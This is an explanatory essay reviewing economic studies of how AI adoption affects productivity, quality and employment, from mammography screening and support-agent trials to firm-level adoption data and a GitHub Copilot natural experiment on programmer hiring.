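A clinic that replaces one radiologist with AI halves its readings and finds 4 percent more cancers. A clinic that keeps both radiologists and adds AI saves no readings and finds 8 percent more. If it relies on AI alone, it finds slightly fewer cancers than before, and a radiologist looks only at the scans that the software flags. (The counts of readings leave out the consensus discussions.)

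MASAI could also have saved far more labor than it did. At the interim point, 30,464 women in the AI group had scans that scored 1 to 7, and radiologists found six cancers among them, about one for every 5,000 readings. If nobody had read those scans, the radiologists would have done roughly 15,900 readings instead of 46,345, which is 81 percent fewer than the 83,231 in the standard group. They would still have found 238 cancers, compared with 203 in the standard group. Reading the same scans a second time would have added about 30,000 readings and found perhaps one more cancer. Lång and colleagues had a radiologist read every scan, partly because the law and ethics of letting AI read alone are unsettled.

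National breast screening programs have also divided AI's benefits differently between time saved and detection. Denmark cut its reading workload by 33.5 percent while detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 screens, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. Germany requires two independent radiologists to read every scan, so AI there raised detection from 5.7 to 6.7 per 1,000 without removing a reader. Neither country assigned women to AI at random, so these figures are weaker evidence than MASAI's.

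In the MASAI trial, quality improved although radiologists spent less time on each woman. Quality can therefore rise even when the quality share of saved time (θ) is zero. The formula for one firm leaves this out because it includes only the quality gains that come from spending saved time on quality.

A forecaster would still have to judge what happens to the radiologists. Better detection doesn't bring in more patients, because the program already invites every woman in the age range, and it creates little extra work. The AI group had 83 more recalls for further tests, which would use less than a tenth of the saved time even if each took a radiologist an hour. If the number of scans is fixed, reading them therefore takes 44 percent fewer hours. Hernström and colleagues expect radiologists to spend the time on more complex work with patients, which is plausible while radiologists are scarce.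 Screening may also expand. Guidelines now also recommend it for women in their forties and early seventies, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a study of the German program. Either change would use hours that a forecast based only on the 44 percent would count as lost.

### Writers and consultants in 2023

Early experiments with language models found the same combination. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang (2023), in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, gave 453 professionals short writing tasks from their own occupations, such as press releases and delicate emails. The half who got access to ChatGPT finished 40 percent faster, and experienced professionals who did not know how the texts had been written scored theirs 18 percent higher. About two thirds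 of the ChatGPT users said they had handed in its first draft unedited. Quality therefore rose without most users spending any of the saved time on the text, even though the researchers paid bonuses for quality.

Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, tested 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On 18 tasks involving inventing and marketing a new shoe, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12 percent more tasks, worked 25 percent faster and produced work that graders rated about 40 percent higher. On a business problem chosen because GPT-4 tended to get it wrong, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer. Current models are much stronger, so the study's boundary between tasks AI does well and tasks it does badly is out of date. The result still matters for measuring quality, because the consultants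 who got the answer wrong had also saved time.

Both experiments used researcher-designed tasks that took at most a few hours, so they are good evidence of how AI can affect a single task but provide little evidence about a whole working week.

### Support agents

*Generative AI at Work* (Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, 2025) studies 5,172 support agents over many months at a company that sells business software, where an AI tool suggested replies during text chats with real customers. The company introduced the tool to different agents at different times, and the researchers compared agents who already had it with agents who did not yet. Managers rather than chance set most of the schedule, so the evidence is weaker than a randomized trial's, although the agents' performance before they got the tool gives little sign of bias.

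Customer service agents with the AI tool resolved 15 percent more problems per hour, and nearly all of that gain came from speed. Each chat took about 9 percent less time, and agents handled more chats at once. The share of problems they solved rose by only about one percentage point, and customers' satisfaction scores did not change measurably. Customers did write more politely and ask for a manager less often, which are signs of better service.

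Results varied with agents' experience and skill. Newer and less skilled agents became about 30 percent more productive, improving in both speed and quality. The most experienced and skilled agents got slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the tool spreads the best agents' habits, which helps beginners but adds little for agents who already have those habits.

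With the same gain, the support department from the first example could answer the same tickets with 87 agents instead of 100. The study tracks individual agents, not the software company's headcount decisions, so it can't show whether the company made such a cut. It found that agents with the tool were less likely to quit, especially new ones. Support departments lose staff quickly, so a lower quit rate saves on hiring and training, which minutes per ticket don't measure. The tool dates from 2020 and 2021 and could only suggest replies. Software that closes tickets by itself would change labor per unit much more.

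### Product developers and office workers

An experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble bears more directly on staffing because it compared one person with two. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2025) asked 776 of the company's commercial and research staff to spend a day developing new product ideas for their own lines of business. They randomly assigned each person to work alone or in a pair, with or without AI, and experts graded the proposals.

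| | Quality, compared with one person without AI | Working time, compared with one person without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pair without AI | +0.24 standard deviations | about the same |
| One person with AI | +0.37 | −16% |
| Pair with AI | +0.39 | −13% |

(An improvement of 0.37 standard deviations would lift a middling proposal above about 64 percent of those written without AI.)

One person with AI did at least as well as a pair without it, in about 42 percent of the pair's combined hours. A manager trying to cut costs could use this result to justify replacing every pair with one person. But pairs with AI were much more likely than any other group to produce a proposal in the top tenth. Product development needs only a few very good ideas, so the second person might be worth paying for even though average quality barely changes. The choice depends on whether the company wants a decent proposal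 cheaply or a small chance of an excellent one.

The best evidence on how people use saved time in their regular work, which a one-day workshop can't show, comes from *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Eleanor Dillon, Sonia Jaffe and colleagues, 2025). The researchers randomly gave some of 7,137 office workers at 66 firms an AI tool inside the email, meeting and writing software they already used. In the second half of the six-month experiment, workers who used the tool spent two hours less on email each week and did less work outside normal hours. The researchers detected no change in how many tasks people did or which ones. They did not measure the quality of the work, so workers may have spent some of the saved time doing it better. The results suggest that workers kept part of the gain as free time, which neither cuts the firm's costs nor improves its product. The firms had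 not yet reorganized work around the tool, so the result describes only the short run.

### What trials of workers leave out

A trial that randomizes workers inside one firm is badly suited to detecting job losses, even if it runs for years. Suppose a firm gives a tool to 50 of its 100 support agents at random, finds that they resolve 15 percent more tickets per hour, and then gives the tool to everyone and cuts the department to 87. If the layoffs are spread evenly, each of the original groups loses six or seven people. A researcher comparing the groups would find no effect on employment, even though the tool eliminated 13 jobs. To detect the loss, the researcher would need payroll data from many firms, some with the tool and some without, as in the studies of how coding assistants affect hiring.

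Worker-level trials measure quality with scores from graders, who aren't buying the work, so the scores can't be used to estimate η, how much sales respond to better quality. A marketing agency whose texts score 18 percent higher may win more clients, or its clients may not notice the difference.

Researchers can measure customers' response by randomly choosing which customers get the AI features. *Generative AI and Firm Productivity* (Lu Fang, Zhe Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments of this kind at a large international online retailer that added AI to seven parts of its service, including answering shoppers' questions before a purchase. Prices and staffing were the same for shoppers with and without the AI features. Sales rose by up to 16.3 percent, depending on the feature, and for some features they did not rise at all, so a forecaster can't assume one value of η even within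 a single company. Some of the extra purchases probably came at the expense of other shops.

### Startups that learned to reorganize

Firm-level experiments can capture decisions that worker-level trials miss, because each firm sets its own hiring plans and finds its own customers. *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) reports one such experiment with 515 startups from around the world in an online training program at the business school INSEAD. The typical startup had four people, according to Nielsen's *Redesigning Workflows for AI*.

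Buteau's *AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work* explains that all 515 startups in the experiment received about $25,000 in credits and tools and attended weekly technical training. The experiment randomized only the content of a weekly one-hour workshop, so it doesn't compare firms that have AI with firms that don't. In the workshop, 255 startups studied companies that had reorganized their work around AI, such as FazeShift, which had automated an entire eight-step process for collecting customers' payments and left people to handle the exceptions. The other 260 startups studied general lessons in entrepreneurship.

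| Outcome | Startups that studied reorganization, compared with the others |
|---|---|
| Uses of AI found | 44% more (8.8 against 6.1) |
| Tasks completed | 12% more |
| Likelihood of gaining paying customers | 18% higher |
| Revenue | 1.9 times as high |
| Outside capital sought | 39.5% less (about $220,000) |
| Demand for labor | No change |

A startup with 1.9 times the revenue and the same demand for labor would need about 47 percent less labor for each dollar of sales. The startups did not dismiss people to achieve this, but without AI they might have hired more, as might the support department that answers 14,300 tickets with its existing agents.

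The revenue figure is less reliable than it looks. The gains were largest among the top tenth of startups, so a few firms account for much of the average. The sums were small. *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, presents a startup that went from nothing to $40,000 in ten weeks as a success. Ten weeks is also too short to tell whether the customers stayed.

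The labor result is based on founders' stated plans. The study's registration, *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation* (2025), defines demand for labor by the job postings a startup expected to make and demand for capital by the investment it expected to need, so neither measure records actual hiring or fundraising. A founder who learns that competitors rely on AI may lower the funding target immediately but revise the hiring plan only when there is work to delegate.

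The experiment also can't show whether firms made a better product or more of the same one. As thinkingaides points out in *The Mapping Problem*, the researchers counted completed tasks but did not measure errors or the quality of the output. This matters for a firm that has replaced a designer or compliance reviewer with software, since design or compliance mistakes may take more than ten weeks to reach a customer. Paying customers are better evidence of quality than a grader's score, but people also buy products because they are cheap or new.

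One startup in the study, which serves field service businesses, turned the jobs of dispatcher, bookkeeper, scheduler and collections clerk into a chain of AI modules. A team of four has no such staff to dismiss, so a change like this barely affects its own demand for labor. If the startup takes customers from an established company that employs people in those jobs, the cuts will happen at that company, which was not in the experiment.

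## How firms that adopt AI compare with firms that do not

Most experiments end before the employer has hired or dismissed anyone because of AI. Company records cover years, so several research teams have used them to compare the growth of firms that adopted AI with that of firms that did not. In most of these studies, the adopters added staff faster. But adopters tend to be firms that were growing anyway, and even if AI did cause the extra hiring, headcount alone is not enough to tell whether a firm is making a better product or just selling more of the same one.

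### Five ways to find the adopters

Researchers can rarely observe a firm's use of AI directly, so they rely on indirect measures. In *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation*, Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2024) measured how much the share of AI workers rose at each firm. To identify those workers, they used 180 million job advertisements to learn which skills go with machine learning, then searched résumés for those skills. In *How Different Uses of AI Shape Labor Demand*, Aghion, Bunel and colleagues (2025) used an official French survey that asks firms whether they use AI and for what.

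Two studies used language models to measure AI adoption from what companies tell investors. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) scored the annual reports of large American companies from 1 (no sign of adoption) to 5 (AI at the core of the business). *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes* (Rice and Guerrini, 2026) examined earnings calls, in which managers present quarterly results and answer analysts' questions. It counts a firm as an adopter once two calls in a row describe actual use or investment.

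*A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) classifies a firm as an AI adopter once it has paid AI vendors at least $100 in each of three consecutive months.

| Study | Sign of adoption | Firms and years | Staff at adopters, compared with other firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babina and colleagues | AI skills on résumés | 1,052 US listed firms outside technology, 2010–18 | 18% more growth over eight years for a large rise in AI staff |
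| Aghion and colleagues | Survey answers | 868 French firms, 2014–22; adoption in 2018–20 | About 5% more |
| Yu and colleagues | Annual reports | 510 US firms, 2016–25 | More at technology firms; mixed elsewhere |
| Rice and Guerrini | Earnings calls | 13,331 listed firms worldwide, 2010–25 | Growth 0.7 points a year slower since late 2022 |
| Kharazian and colleagues | Payments to AI vendors | 21,559 US firms, 2021–26 | 10.2% more at heavy spenders, no change at light spenders |

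These measures can disagree about the same company. Babina and colleagues use Caterpillar as an example of a firm with many uses for AI, from computer vision in its machinery to analytics for machine operators. Yu and colleagues place it among the non-users, with a score of 1 in every year from 2016 to 2025, because their score depends on what a company writes in its annual report. Misclassifying AI users this way usually makes the difference between the groups look smaller than it is.

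Each measure also captures some kinds of adopters better than others. Résumé data mostly misses a firm that buys chat subscriptions for everyone but hires no AI specialists. Payment records miss the use of free tools. Managers on earnings calls may overstate how much their staff use AI.

### Adopters were already growing

*Selection* distorts comparisons when firms that adopt AI were already growing differently from firms that don't. Suppose a firm with 100 employees has been growing 5 percent a year and continues at that rate after adopting AI, which has no effect on its growth. After two years it has 110 employees, while a competitor without AI that grows 1 percent a year has gone from 100 to 102. A researcher who compares the two finds the adopter 8 percent larger and may credit AI with jobs the firm would have added anyway.

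If firms that were already growing faster are more likely to adopt AI, comparing them with non-adopters can make AI seem to raise employment when it lowers it. Suppose a firm with 100 employees would grow 5 percent a year without AI, but adopting AI slows its growth to 3 percent. After two years it has 106 employees, four fewer than it would have had without AI but 4 percent more than a competitor that has 102 and did not adopt AI. A better comparison is with a firm that also grows 5 percent a year and will adopt AI later but hasn't yet.

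| What AI does at the adopter | Staff after two years | Compared with the slow-growing firm without AI (102) | Compared with the later adopter (110) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing; growth stays at 5% | 110 | +8% | 0 |
| Slows growth from 5% to 3% | 106 | +4% | −4% |

The same pattern appears in the payment data, where the median adopter grew 6.0 percent in the year before it adopted AI, against 1.6 percent for firms that never adopted. Kharazian and colleagues find that after adoption, firms that spent lightly on AI had 6.5 percent more staff than never-adopters. They had 0.6 percent fewer staff than firms that adopted later, but that gap could easily be chance. The light spenders' apparent gain is therefore entirely due to which firms chose to adopt AI, rather than to any effect of adopting it.

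French firms that adopted AI were larger than non-adopters, with an average of 108 employees against 35. Engineers also made up more of their workforce, at 18 percent against 6 percent.

Comparing early and late adopters removes steady differences in growth, but it can't remove the effect of an event that leads a firm both to adopt AI and to hire. If a software firm wins a big contract in March, it may buy AI licenses in April and hire 20 people by summer. Its growth before April looks like that of any later adopter, so researchers would attribute the 20 jobs to AI. To rule this out, they need something that changes a firm's use of AI without changing its prospects, such as the natural experiment in purchases of GitHub's coding assistant Copilot. Danish payroll records offer another check.

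### Growth through new products, 2010–18

Babina and colleagues find that American firms that invested more in AI grew faster. If one firm's share of AI workers rose by one standard deviation more than another's, the first firm gained 19.5 percent more in sales, 18.1 percent more in employment and 22.3 percent more in market value over eight years.

To find out how these firms grew, the team counted their patents and trademarks. A *product patent* mostly claims a new thing, and a *process patent* mostly claims a new way of making something. Firms register trademarks when a new product or service is ready to sell.

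| Change over eight years at the firm with more AI investment | |
|---|---|
| Trademarks | +13% |
| Product patents | +23% |
| Process patents | about zero |
| Sales per worker | about zero |
| Cost of goods sold | +18% |
| Operating expenses | +19% |

The gap between product and process patents is the most direct evidence in these studies that adopters used AI to improve or extend what they sell. Their costs rose about as fast as their sales, which gives no sign that they were making the same things more cheaply. Babina and colleagues cite Moderna as an example, which used AI in developing its COVID-19 vaccine in 65 days.

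But the patent counts probably miss some cost-cutting. A support department that answers tickets faster has changed its process without inventing anything it could patent. The patent results also cover only 619 firms. Two other studies are less one-sided. Morse and Nain (2026) find that what they call AI-absorbing innovation raises employment, but through both product and process innovation. Acharya, Shao and Xu (2026), in *AI and Productivity*, date adoption by when firms installed AI products. Adopters later patented more than non-adopters, and a higher share of their patents built on technology the firm already had. Babina and colleagues found almost no growth among the smallest third of firms, whereas the increase in patenting that Acharya and colleagues found was not concentrated among large firms.

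Selection is less likely to explain the American results than those of any other study here. Firms that invested in AI had been growing at the same rate as other firms, and they began to grow faster only two to three years after investing. This is evidence against the idea that AI hiring simply followed growth, but some other event could have caused both.

To address that problem, Babina and colleagues looked at which universities firms recruited from. Some firms had long hired science and engineering graduates from universities that happened to be strong in AI research. When commercial interest in AI took off around 2012, these firms could find AI specialists more easily. They had not been growing faster than other firms before 2010, and they had not stepped up their hiring from those universities. The resulting extra AI investment raised sales by about 32 percent and employment by 33 percent.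 These estimates are imprecise, and graduates of such universities may have other valuable skills, though the team controlled for the universities' strength in computer science and their general rank.

AI adopters' growth did not come only from competitors' losses, whereas French manufacturers that adopted robots grew largely because competitors shrank. Among listed firms, employment grew about 20 percent more in industries that invested one standard deviation more in AI. The gain was smaller but still present in data that included private firms. Industries that invest more in AI also differ from others in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the firm-level result.

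All of this concerns an earlier kind of AI. In the 2010s, a firm usually needed specialists to build a prediction model for a particular purpose, and firms that hire machine learning engineers often want something new to sell. A company can now subscribe to a general language model and use it the same day to draft invoices.

### How the effect depended on use in France

Aghion and colleagues compared 232 French firms that adopted AI between 2018 and 2020 with 636 that didn't. Adoption was associated with an increase of about 5 percent in both employment and sales. Aghion and colleagues conclude that higher productivity let the firms grow enough to outweigh any displacement of workers. Rice and Guerrini include a 2026 study of European firms by Aldasoro and colleagues among the studies that link AI to higher sales, employment or labor productivity.

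The French survey distinguishes seven uses of AI, so the team could examine them separately. In occupations rated as both highly exposed to AI and easy to replace, employment grew at adopting firms, contrary to what the ratings would suggest. It grew where firms used AI for production processes or for information and communications technology (ICT) security, but fell slightly where they used AI for administration.

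This fits the economic models, in which a firm cuts hours on work whose quality customers can't see, such as internal paperwork. Better security or production can improve what customers get, or let the firm take on more work.

The same kind of use could also have different effects in different jobs. In occupations with little exposure to AI, employment fell at firms that used AI for marketing and sales and rose at firms that used it for production. A single exposure score for each occupation leaves out this variation.

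Selection is less of a problem for the differences between uses than for the 5 percent average, because the firms that used AI for security and those that used it for administration were all adopters. Growth among adopters in general would not by itself make one group hire while the other cut. The two groups may still have differed, since a growing firm has more systems to protect and a struggling one has more reason to trim its back office. There are also few firms for each use, with 232 adopters divided among seven uses. Aghion and colleagues acknowledge that shocks to demand could have affected both adoption and employment, and that their data predate generative AI.

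### Listed firms before and after ChatGPT

Rice and Guerrini, economists at the Central Bank of Ireland and the European Central Bank, have data from before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They matched each of 1,296 AI adopters with a firm that never adopted AI but was in the same broad sector and had similar size, margins and past growth. They then compared the two groups' growth in each period.

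| Adopters' annual growth compared with matched firms, in percentage points | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | −0.3 (may be chance) | −0.7 |
| Revenue | −1.8 | +0.7 (may be chance) |
| Revenue per employee | −1.4 | +1.6 (borderline) |

Before ChatGPT's release, adopters' sales fell behind those of similar firms, but adopters did not cut staff. Rice and Guerrini interpret this as the early, costly part of a productivity J-curve. The result conflicts with the growth that Babina and colleagues found, although their data end in 2018, and AI rarely came up in earnings calls before then. After ChatGPT's release, adopters' sales kept up with those of similar firms while their staff grew more slowly. This result comes closest, among these studies, to the cost-cutting use.

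The evidence of a change is stronger for sales than for jobs. The two employment figures, −0.3 and −0.7, are too close together, given their margins of error, to establish that AI's effect on hiring changed. Revenue per employee moved by three percentage points, which is much harder to explain by chance.

The uses of AI that firms described also shifted toward internal work. In 2015, 80 percent of the few firms that reported using AI described only products or features for customers. By the end of 2025, the largest group, 46 percent, described both customer-facing and internal uses, and about 20 percent described only internal ones. This shift is consistent with slower hiring, but Rice and Guerrini don't test whether the firms with internal uses were the ones whose hiring slowed.

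Ordinary selection can't easily explain this result. If growing firms were more likely to adopt AI, AI would appear to raise employment growth, but here growth fell. Selection could instead exaggerate the fall, because a company about to restructure has a reason to talk about AI on its earnings calls, and matching on past growth would not reveal its plans. Rice and Guerrini list this among their caveats. The fall was concentrated in medium-sized firms, whose employment growth was 1.9 points lower over the whole period, while the change at small and large firms could be chance.

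### Heavy spenders on AI

In the payment data, by contrast, the third of adopters that spent most on AI per employee had 10.2 percent higher headcount, on average over the first 24 months, than similar firms that had not yet adopted. The gap was close to zero at first and reached about 21 percent after one year and 57 percent after two, although fewer firms have been using AI for that long. Entry-level jobs grew by 12 percent, and customer service jobs, which are vulnerable according to exposure scores, grew by 6.3 percent.

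These firms averaged 27 employees, compared with more than 100 at firms that never adopted AI. About a third of all adopters had venture capital funding, compared with a tenth of other firms, and a startup with money to spend can hire quickly whether or not it uses AI. When Kharazian and colleagues divided the sample by sector, only the Information sector, which includes software and media companies, had a clear gain.

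The small size of the spending also raises doubts about whether AI caused the firms to expand. Heavy spenders paid about $34 per employee each month in their first three months. At that rate, a firm of 27 would spend roughly $11,000 a year. Hiring a tenth more staff at these firms' average salary would cost it around $340,000 a year. AI tools might bring in enough business to pay for that, but the subscriptions may equally be one of many things that an expanding firm buys.

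Comparing adopters with later adopters removes much of the selection bias, but some remains for heavy spenders. Their headcount differed measurably from the comparison group's in three of the eleven months tested before adoption, when AI could not yet have had an effect. The finding that light spending on AI changed headcount little does not have this problem, so it is more reliable than the 10.2 percent figure for heavy spenders.

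The study also counts a firm only in months when it has at least five employees and spends at least $5,000 through Ramp, the payments company that supplied the data. A startup that fails therefore leaves the sample instead of adding to the measured job losses.

Two of the three researchers work for Ramp, which processes companies' card and bill payments, and the third works for Revelio Labs, which supplied the workforce data. Ramp has a commercial interest in companies spending more on AI, and the paper advises young people to choose employers that use AI. But the researchers report the results that weaken their case, including the flat result for light spenders and the concentration of the effect in one sector, and they write that "the mechanism remains unresolved."

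The growth at firms that spend heavily on AI and the slower hiring at listed companies could both be real. One possible explanation, which neither study tests, is that small software firms are expanding with AI while larger, established firms hire less. Some of the small firms' growth may also come from winning the larger firms' customers, which the studies don't test either.

### Large American companies

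In their S&P 500 study, Yu and colleagues also measured profits, comparing each firm with itself over time and allowing for changes common to all firms in a given year. Outside technology, firms in the early stages of adoption had profit margins 2 to 3 percentage points lower than when they used no AI, while firms that reached the top score had margins about 13 points higher. Revenue per employee was no higher at any stage.

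The gain in margin is uncertain because only 19 firms outside technology reached the top score. Technology firms are better represented at that score, and their gain was about 5 points. Higher margins could come from cutting costs or from selling a better product at a higher price.

In the technology sector, headcount rose with AI adoption and was about 36 percent higher at the top adoption score than at the bottom. In other sectors, firms that scored 2 to 4 had 2 to 6 percent fewer employees than before they adopted AI, and firms that scored 5 had about 20 percent more. Yu and colleagues lean toward reverse causality, in which large firms adopt AI sooner because they have more data and can spread the fixed costs over more sales. They make no causal claims, and the headcount differences may reflect which firms choose to adopt AI rather than the effects of adopting it.

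The data also end too early to include some of the largest cuts. Block scores a 4 for 2025 but announced its layoffs in February 2026. Yu and colleagues count about 30,000 job cuts at Oracle and 16,000 at Amazon in the first quarter of 2026, and note that almost all the companies cutting jobs gave AI-related restructuring as the main reason.

### Why headcount can't separate better output from more output

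Even if a study fully solved the selection problem, a rise in staff would not show how the firm used AI. Suppose three firms each have 100 workers who make 100 units a week, each unit sells for $100, and labor is the only cost.

| | Cuts its price | Improves its product | Was growing anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor per unit | −10% | no change | no change |
| Price | −10% | no change | no change |
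| Units sold | +22% | +10% | +10% |
| Quality | no change | better | no change |
| **Employment** | **+10%** | **+10%** | **+10%** |
| **Revenue** | **+10%** | **+10%** | **+10%** |
| **Revenue per worker** | **no change** | **no change** | **no change** |

The firm that was growing anyway has bought AI software but doesn't use it. All three firms would look identical to a researcher who had only their payroll and sales data.

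Sales per worker stayed flat at American firms that invested in AI in the 2010s, but this is weak evidence against cost-cutting, because a firm that lowers its price as fast as its labor per unit also has flat sales per worker. The patents and trademarks are stronger evidence. The payment study has no sales figures, so the 10.2 percent could come from any of the three firms.

Whether firms use AI to cut prices or to improve their products matters for a labor forecast. Further price cuts add jobs only until customers have enough of the product, as happened with cotton cloth, while further improvements add jobs only if buyers can still see a difference.

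Records of how employees spend their time would help to distinguish these firms. Chen and Stratton discuss the case of software developers in *Does AI Assistance Mean Engineers Are Doing Less Coding Work?*, an article on the website of the software vendor Jellyfish. Supporters of AI coding tools expect engineers to spend less time on routine code and more on complex, creative work, which would be a quality-augmenting use. Critics say that firms just demand more code, which is closer to the output-expanding use. The article's subtitle, "Maybe Not," suggests that engineers may be coding as much as before. That would favor the critics, unless the additional code consists of tests and repairs that make the software more reliable.

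## Studies that isolate the effect of adopting AI

Software teams use GitHub, a Microsoft company, to store and review code. Its sales calendar led some firms to adopt AI earlier than others for a reason unrelated to their prospects. Studies using Danish payroll records and corporate payment data lack such a difference in timing, but they track what firms did after adopting AI more closely than earlier studies could.

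### GitHub's contract reviews

*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) studies 5,414 companies that were already using GitHub in January 2023, when GitHub began selling its AI coding assistant, Copilot, to large organizations. These companies employ 45 million people, including about 38 percent of U.S. programmers. Copilot suggested lines of code as a developer typed and answered questions about the code in a chat window.

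At a large company, lawyers, security staff and the purchasing department must approve a tool like Copilot before developers can install it, and bringing them together takes effort. Each company already had a scheduled review of its GitHub contract, usually once a year, at which the same people met GitHub's sales staff. A company with a review in February 2023 could consider Copilot then with little extra effort, while one with a review in November had to wait or start a separate approval process.

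GitHub set these dates before Copilot for large organizations went on sale, so they should be unrelated to how fast a company was about to grow. The dates therefore create a *natural experiment*, in which circumstances assign firms to groups almost at random. Raymond and Dillon compared companies that had reached their review with companies still waiting for theirs in the same month.

The reviews increased Copilot adoption. Before the review, about 4 percent of the companies without Copilot bought it each month. That rate did not rise as the review approached, but it jumped in the month of the review. A year later, companies were about 20 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than if they had not yet been reviewed. Companies with early and late reviews had similar staff and had been hiring at similar rates. Those with early reviews were larger, because GitHub's salespeople had signed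 their biggest customers early in the year, but allowing for different trends by size and industry barely changed the results.

An ordinary comparison of the same companies could suggest that AI either reduces or increases employment, depending on the measure. Compared with companies that never bought Copilot, eventual buyers' technical hiring fell by about 10 percent after ChatGPT's release, while their technical headcount rose by about 7 percent. The buyers had hired rapidly in 2021 and slowed down in 2022, before Copilot went on sale.

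### Fewer junior programmers

Twelve months after a review, companies hired 7.6 percent fewer technical workers per month than they would have if the review had not yet taken place. The 95 percent confidence interval ranges from almost no decline to a decline of about 14 percent.

This is an average over all the companies that had a review, but the review led only about one in five of them to adopt Copilot. If the review didn't change hiring at the others, the whole fall came from the companies it led to adopt. In quarterly data, the review lowered the logarithm of technical hiring by 0.073 and raised the probability of adoption by 0.215. Dividing the first number by the second gives a fall of 0.34 in the logarithm, or 29 percent, at companies that adopted because of the review.

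| Change four quarters after the review | All companies with a review | Companies the review led to adopt | 95% interval for those companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical workers hired | −7% | −29% | −61% to +9% |
| Junior software engineers hired | −10% | −40% | −72% to +1% |
| Experienced software engineers hired | −3% | −15% | −56% to +64% |
| Technical workers leaving | +3% | +17% | −28% to +89% |

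The 29 percent is therefore a rough estimate, and its interval includes zero. The evidence that Copilot caused no departures is also weak for the adopting companies, but the data for all companies with a review rule out a rise in departures of more than about 12 percent.

Hiring could have fallen because of something else that happened at the reviews, such as a yearly reset of hiring budgets. Raymond and Dillon tested this by treating each review as if it had taken place a year earlier, before Copilot was available, and found no significant change in hiring. But that test covers only two quarters, and most of the real decline came in the third and fourth. Stronger evidence is that the same companies did not hire fewer accountants, which they would have done in a general hiring freeze. They also advertised fewer technical jobs but took no longer to fill them, which suggests that they wanted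 fewer people rather than had trouble finding them.

To learn which jobs accounted for the decline, Raymond and Dillon had an AI model read job descriptions from before Copilot's launch and estimate how much of each role was coding. The share ranged from 47 percent for software engineers to 5 percent for design engineers, who mostly design hardware and physical products. Hiring fell among junior workers in code-heavy roles, but it did not fall more among junior workers or in code-heavy roles overall. Code-heavy roles accounted for 72 percent of junior technical hires before Copilot, and Raymond and Dillon estimate that adoption reduced the share to 52 percent.

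Their explanation resembles the distinction between strong and weak bundles of tasks. A junior programmer's work consists largely of separate pieces that someone else can specify, hand over and check easily. An experienced engineer also writes code, but designs the system and is responsible for the result as well. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found in their study of customer support agents that beginners gained the most from AI, but a firm does not necessarily want more beginners when a tool makes them more productive.

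#### What the companies did with the gain

Raymond and Dillon apply the identity L = Q × h to each group of workers, where L is labor, Q is the amount of software a company produces, and h is the labor needed per unit of software. They observe L but not Q or h. If Copilot had only led companies to write more software, their need for junior and experienced engineers would have risen in the same proportion. The gap between the two groups must therefore come from changes in who does which tasks or how fast they do them.

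In its first year, slow cost-cutting would reduce hiring without detectably changing headcount. The average company in the study had 823 technical workers and hired about 18 a month, so a 7.6 percent fall in hiring means about 16 fewer hires in a year, or 2 percent of technical staff. The estimated fall in headcount is similar, at 1.6 percent, but too small to distinguish from chance. Dividing it by the effect on adoption, as for hiring, would imply a fall of about 8 percent at the companies the review led to adopt, again with an interval that includes zero. The lack of a detectable change in headcount therefore mostly means that a year was too short to tell whether headcount fell.

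The companies may also have started hiring better-qualified staff. After a review, newly hired experienced software engineers had, on average, 1.3 more years since their bachelor's degree and were 4.7 percentage points more likely to have a graduate degree. Suppose a company used to hire ten junior engineers at $100,000 a year and ten experienced ones at $160,000. It now hires nine juniors, which saves $100,000. If each year of experience adds 3 percent to pay, the ten experienced engineers cost about $62,000 more than before. The company has spent more than half of the saving on better-qualified people, which may improve its software.

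The true increase is probably smaller than 1.3 years. If only a fifth of the companies changed their hiring because of the review, the increase at that fifth would have to be nearly seven years to produce an average of 1.3 across all the companies. Experienced software engineers at these companies previously averaged 8.7 years since their degree, so an increase that large is hard to believe, though there may still have been a smaller one.

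The study has no data on software quality or sales. Managers may also have cut hiring because they expected Copilot to save time, whether or not it had yet done so. If it had not, there was no gain to divide between cost and quality, and companies that overestimated the tool may hire more juniors again.

Copilot also explains only part of the slump in technical hiring. Between 2022 and 2024, hiring of technical workers at these companies fell by 29 percent (unrelated to the other 29 percent figure). Raymond and Dillon attribute between 10 and 51 percent of that fall to Copilot. The higher figure assumes that companies that would have bought Copilot anyway reacted as strongly as those that bought it because of the review. Even then, about half of the fall had other causes, such as higher interest rates or a correction after the pandemic hiring boom.

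### Danish firms and their own past

The Copilot study covers one product at very large companies. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), by economists at Denmark's central bank, covers all kinds of AI at Danish firms of many sizes. It combines an official survey of firms' technology use with a register of every wage payment in the country. The European Union's statistics office dropped the AI questions from its version of the survey in 2022, but Denmark kept asking them, so the economists could identify firms that first used AI in 2023 and follow their monthly employment until late 2025.

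The firms that adopted AI were larger than others and employed more people in occupations exposed to AI, so Bonin and colleagues did not compare headcounts directly. They extended each firm's employment trend from 2021 and 2022 and measured how far its later employment deviated from that trend. For example, a firm that had 50 employees at the end of 2022 and had been adding two a year would be expected to have 56 at the end of 2025. If it still has 50, it is 11 percent below its trend, even if it has dismissed nobody. They then compared the adopters' deviations with those of firms in the same narrow industry that reported no use of AI.

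| Employment at firms that adopted AI in 2023, compared with their own path and with non-adopters | |
|---|---|
| All adopters, after two years | −6% |
| All adopters, late 2025 | −11% |
| Adopters with fewer than 100 full-time staff, late 2025 | about −15% |
| Larger adopters, late 2025 | no significant change |
| Adopters' jobs in occupations exposed to AI | −25% |
| Adopters' other jobs | −7% |

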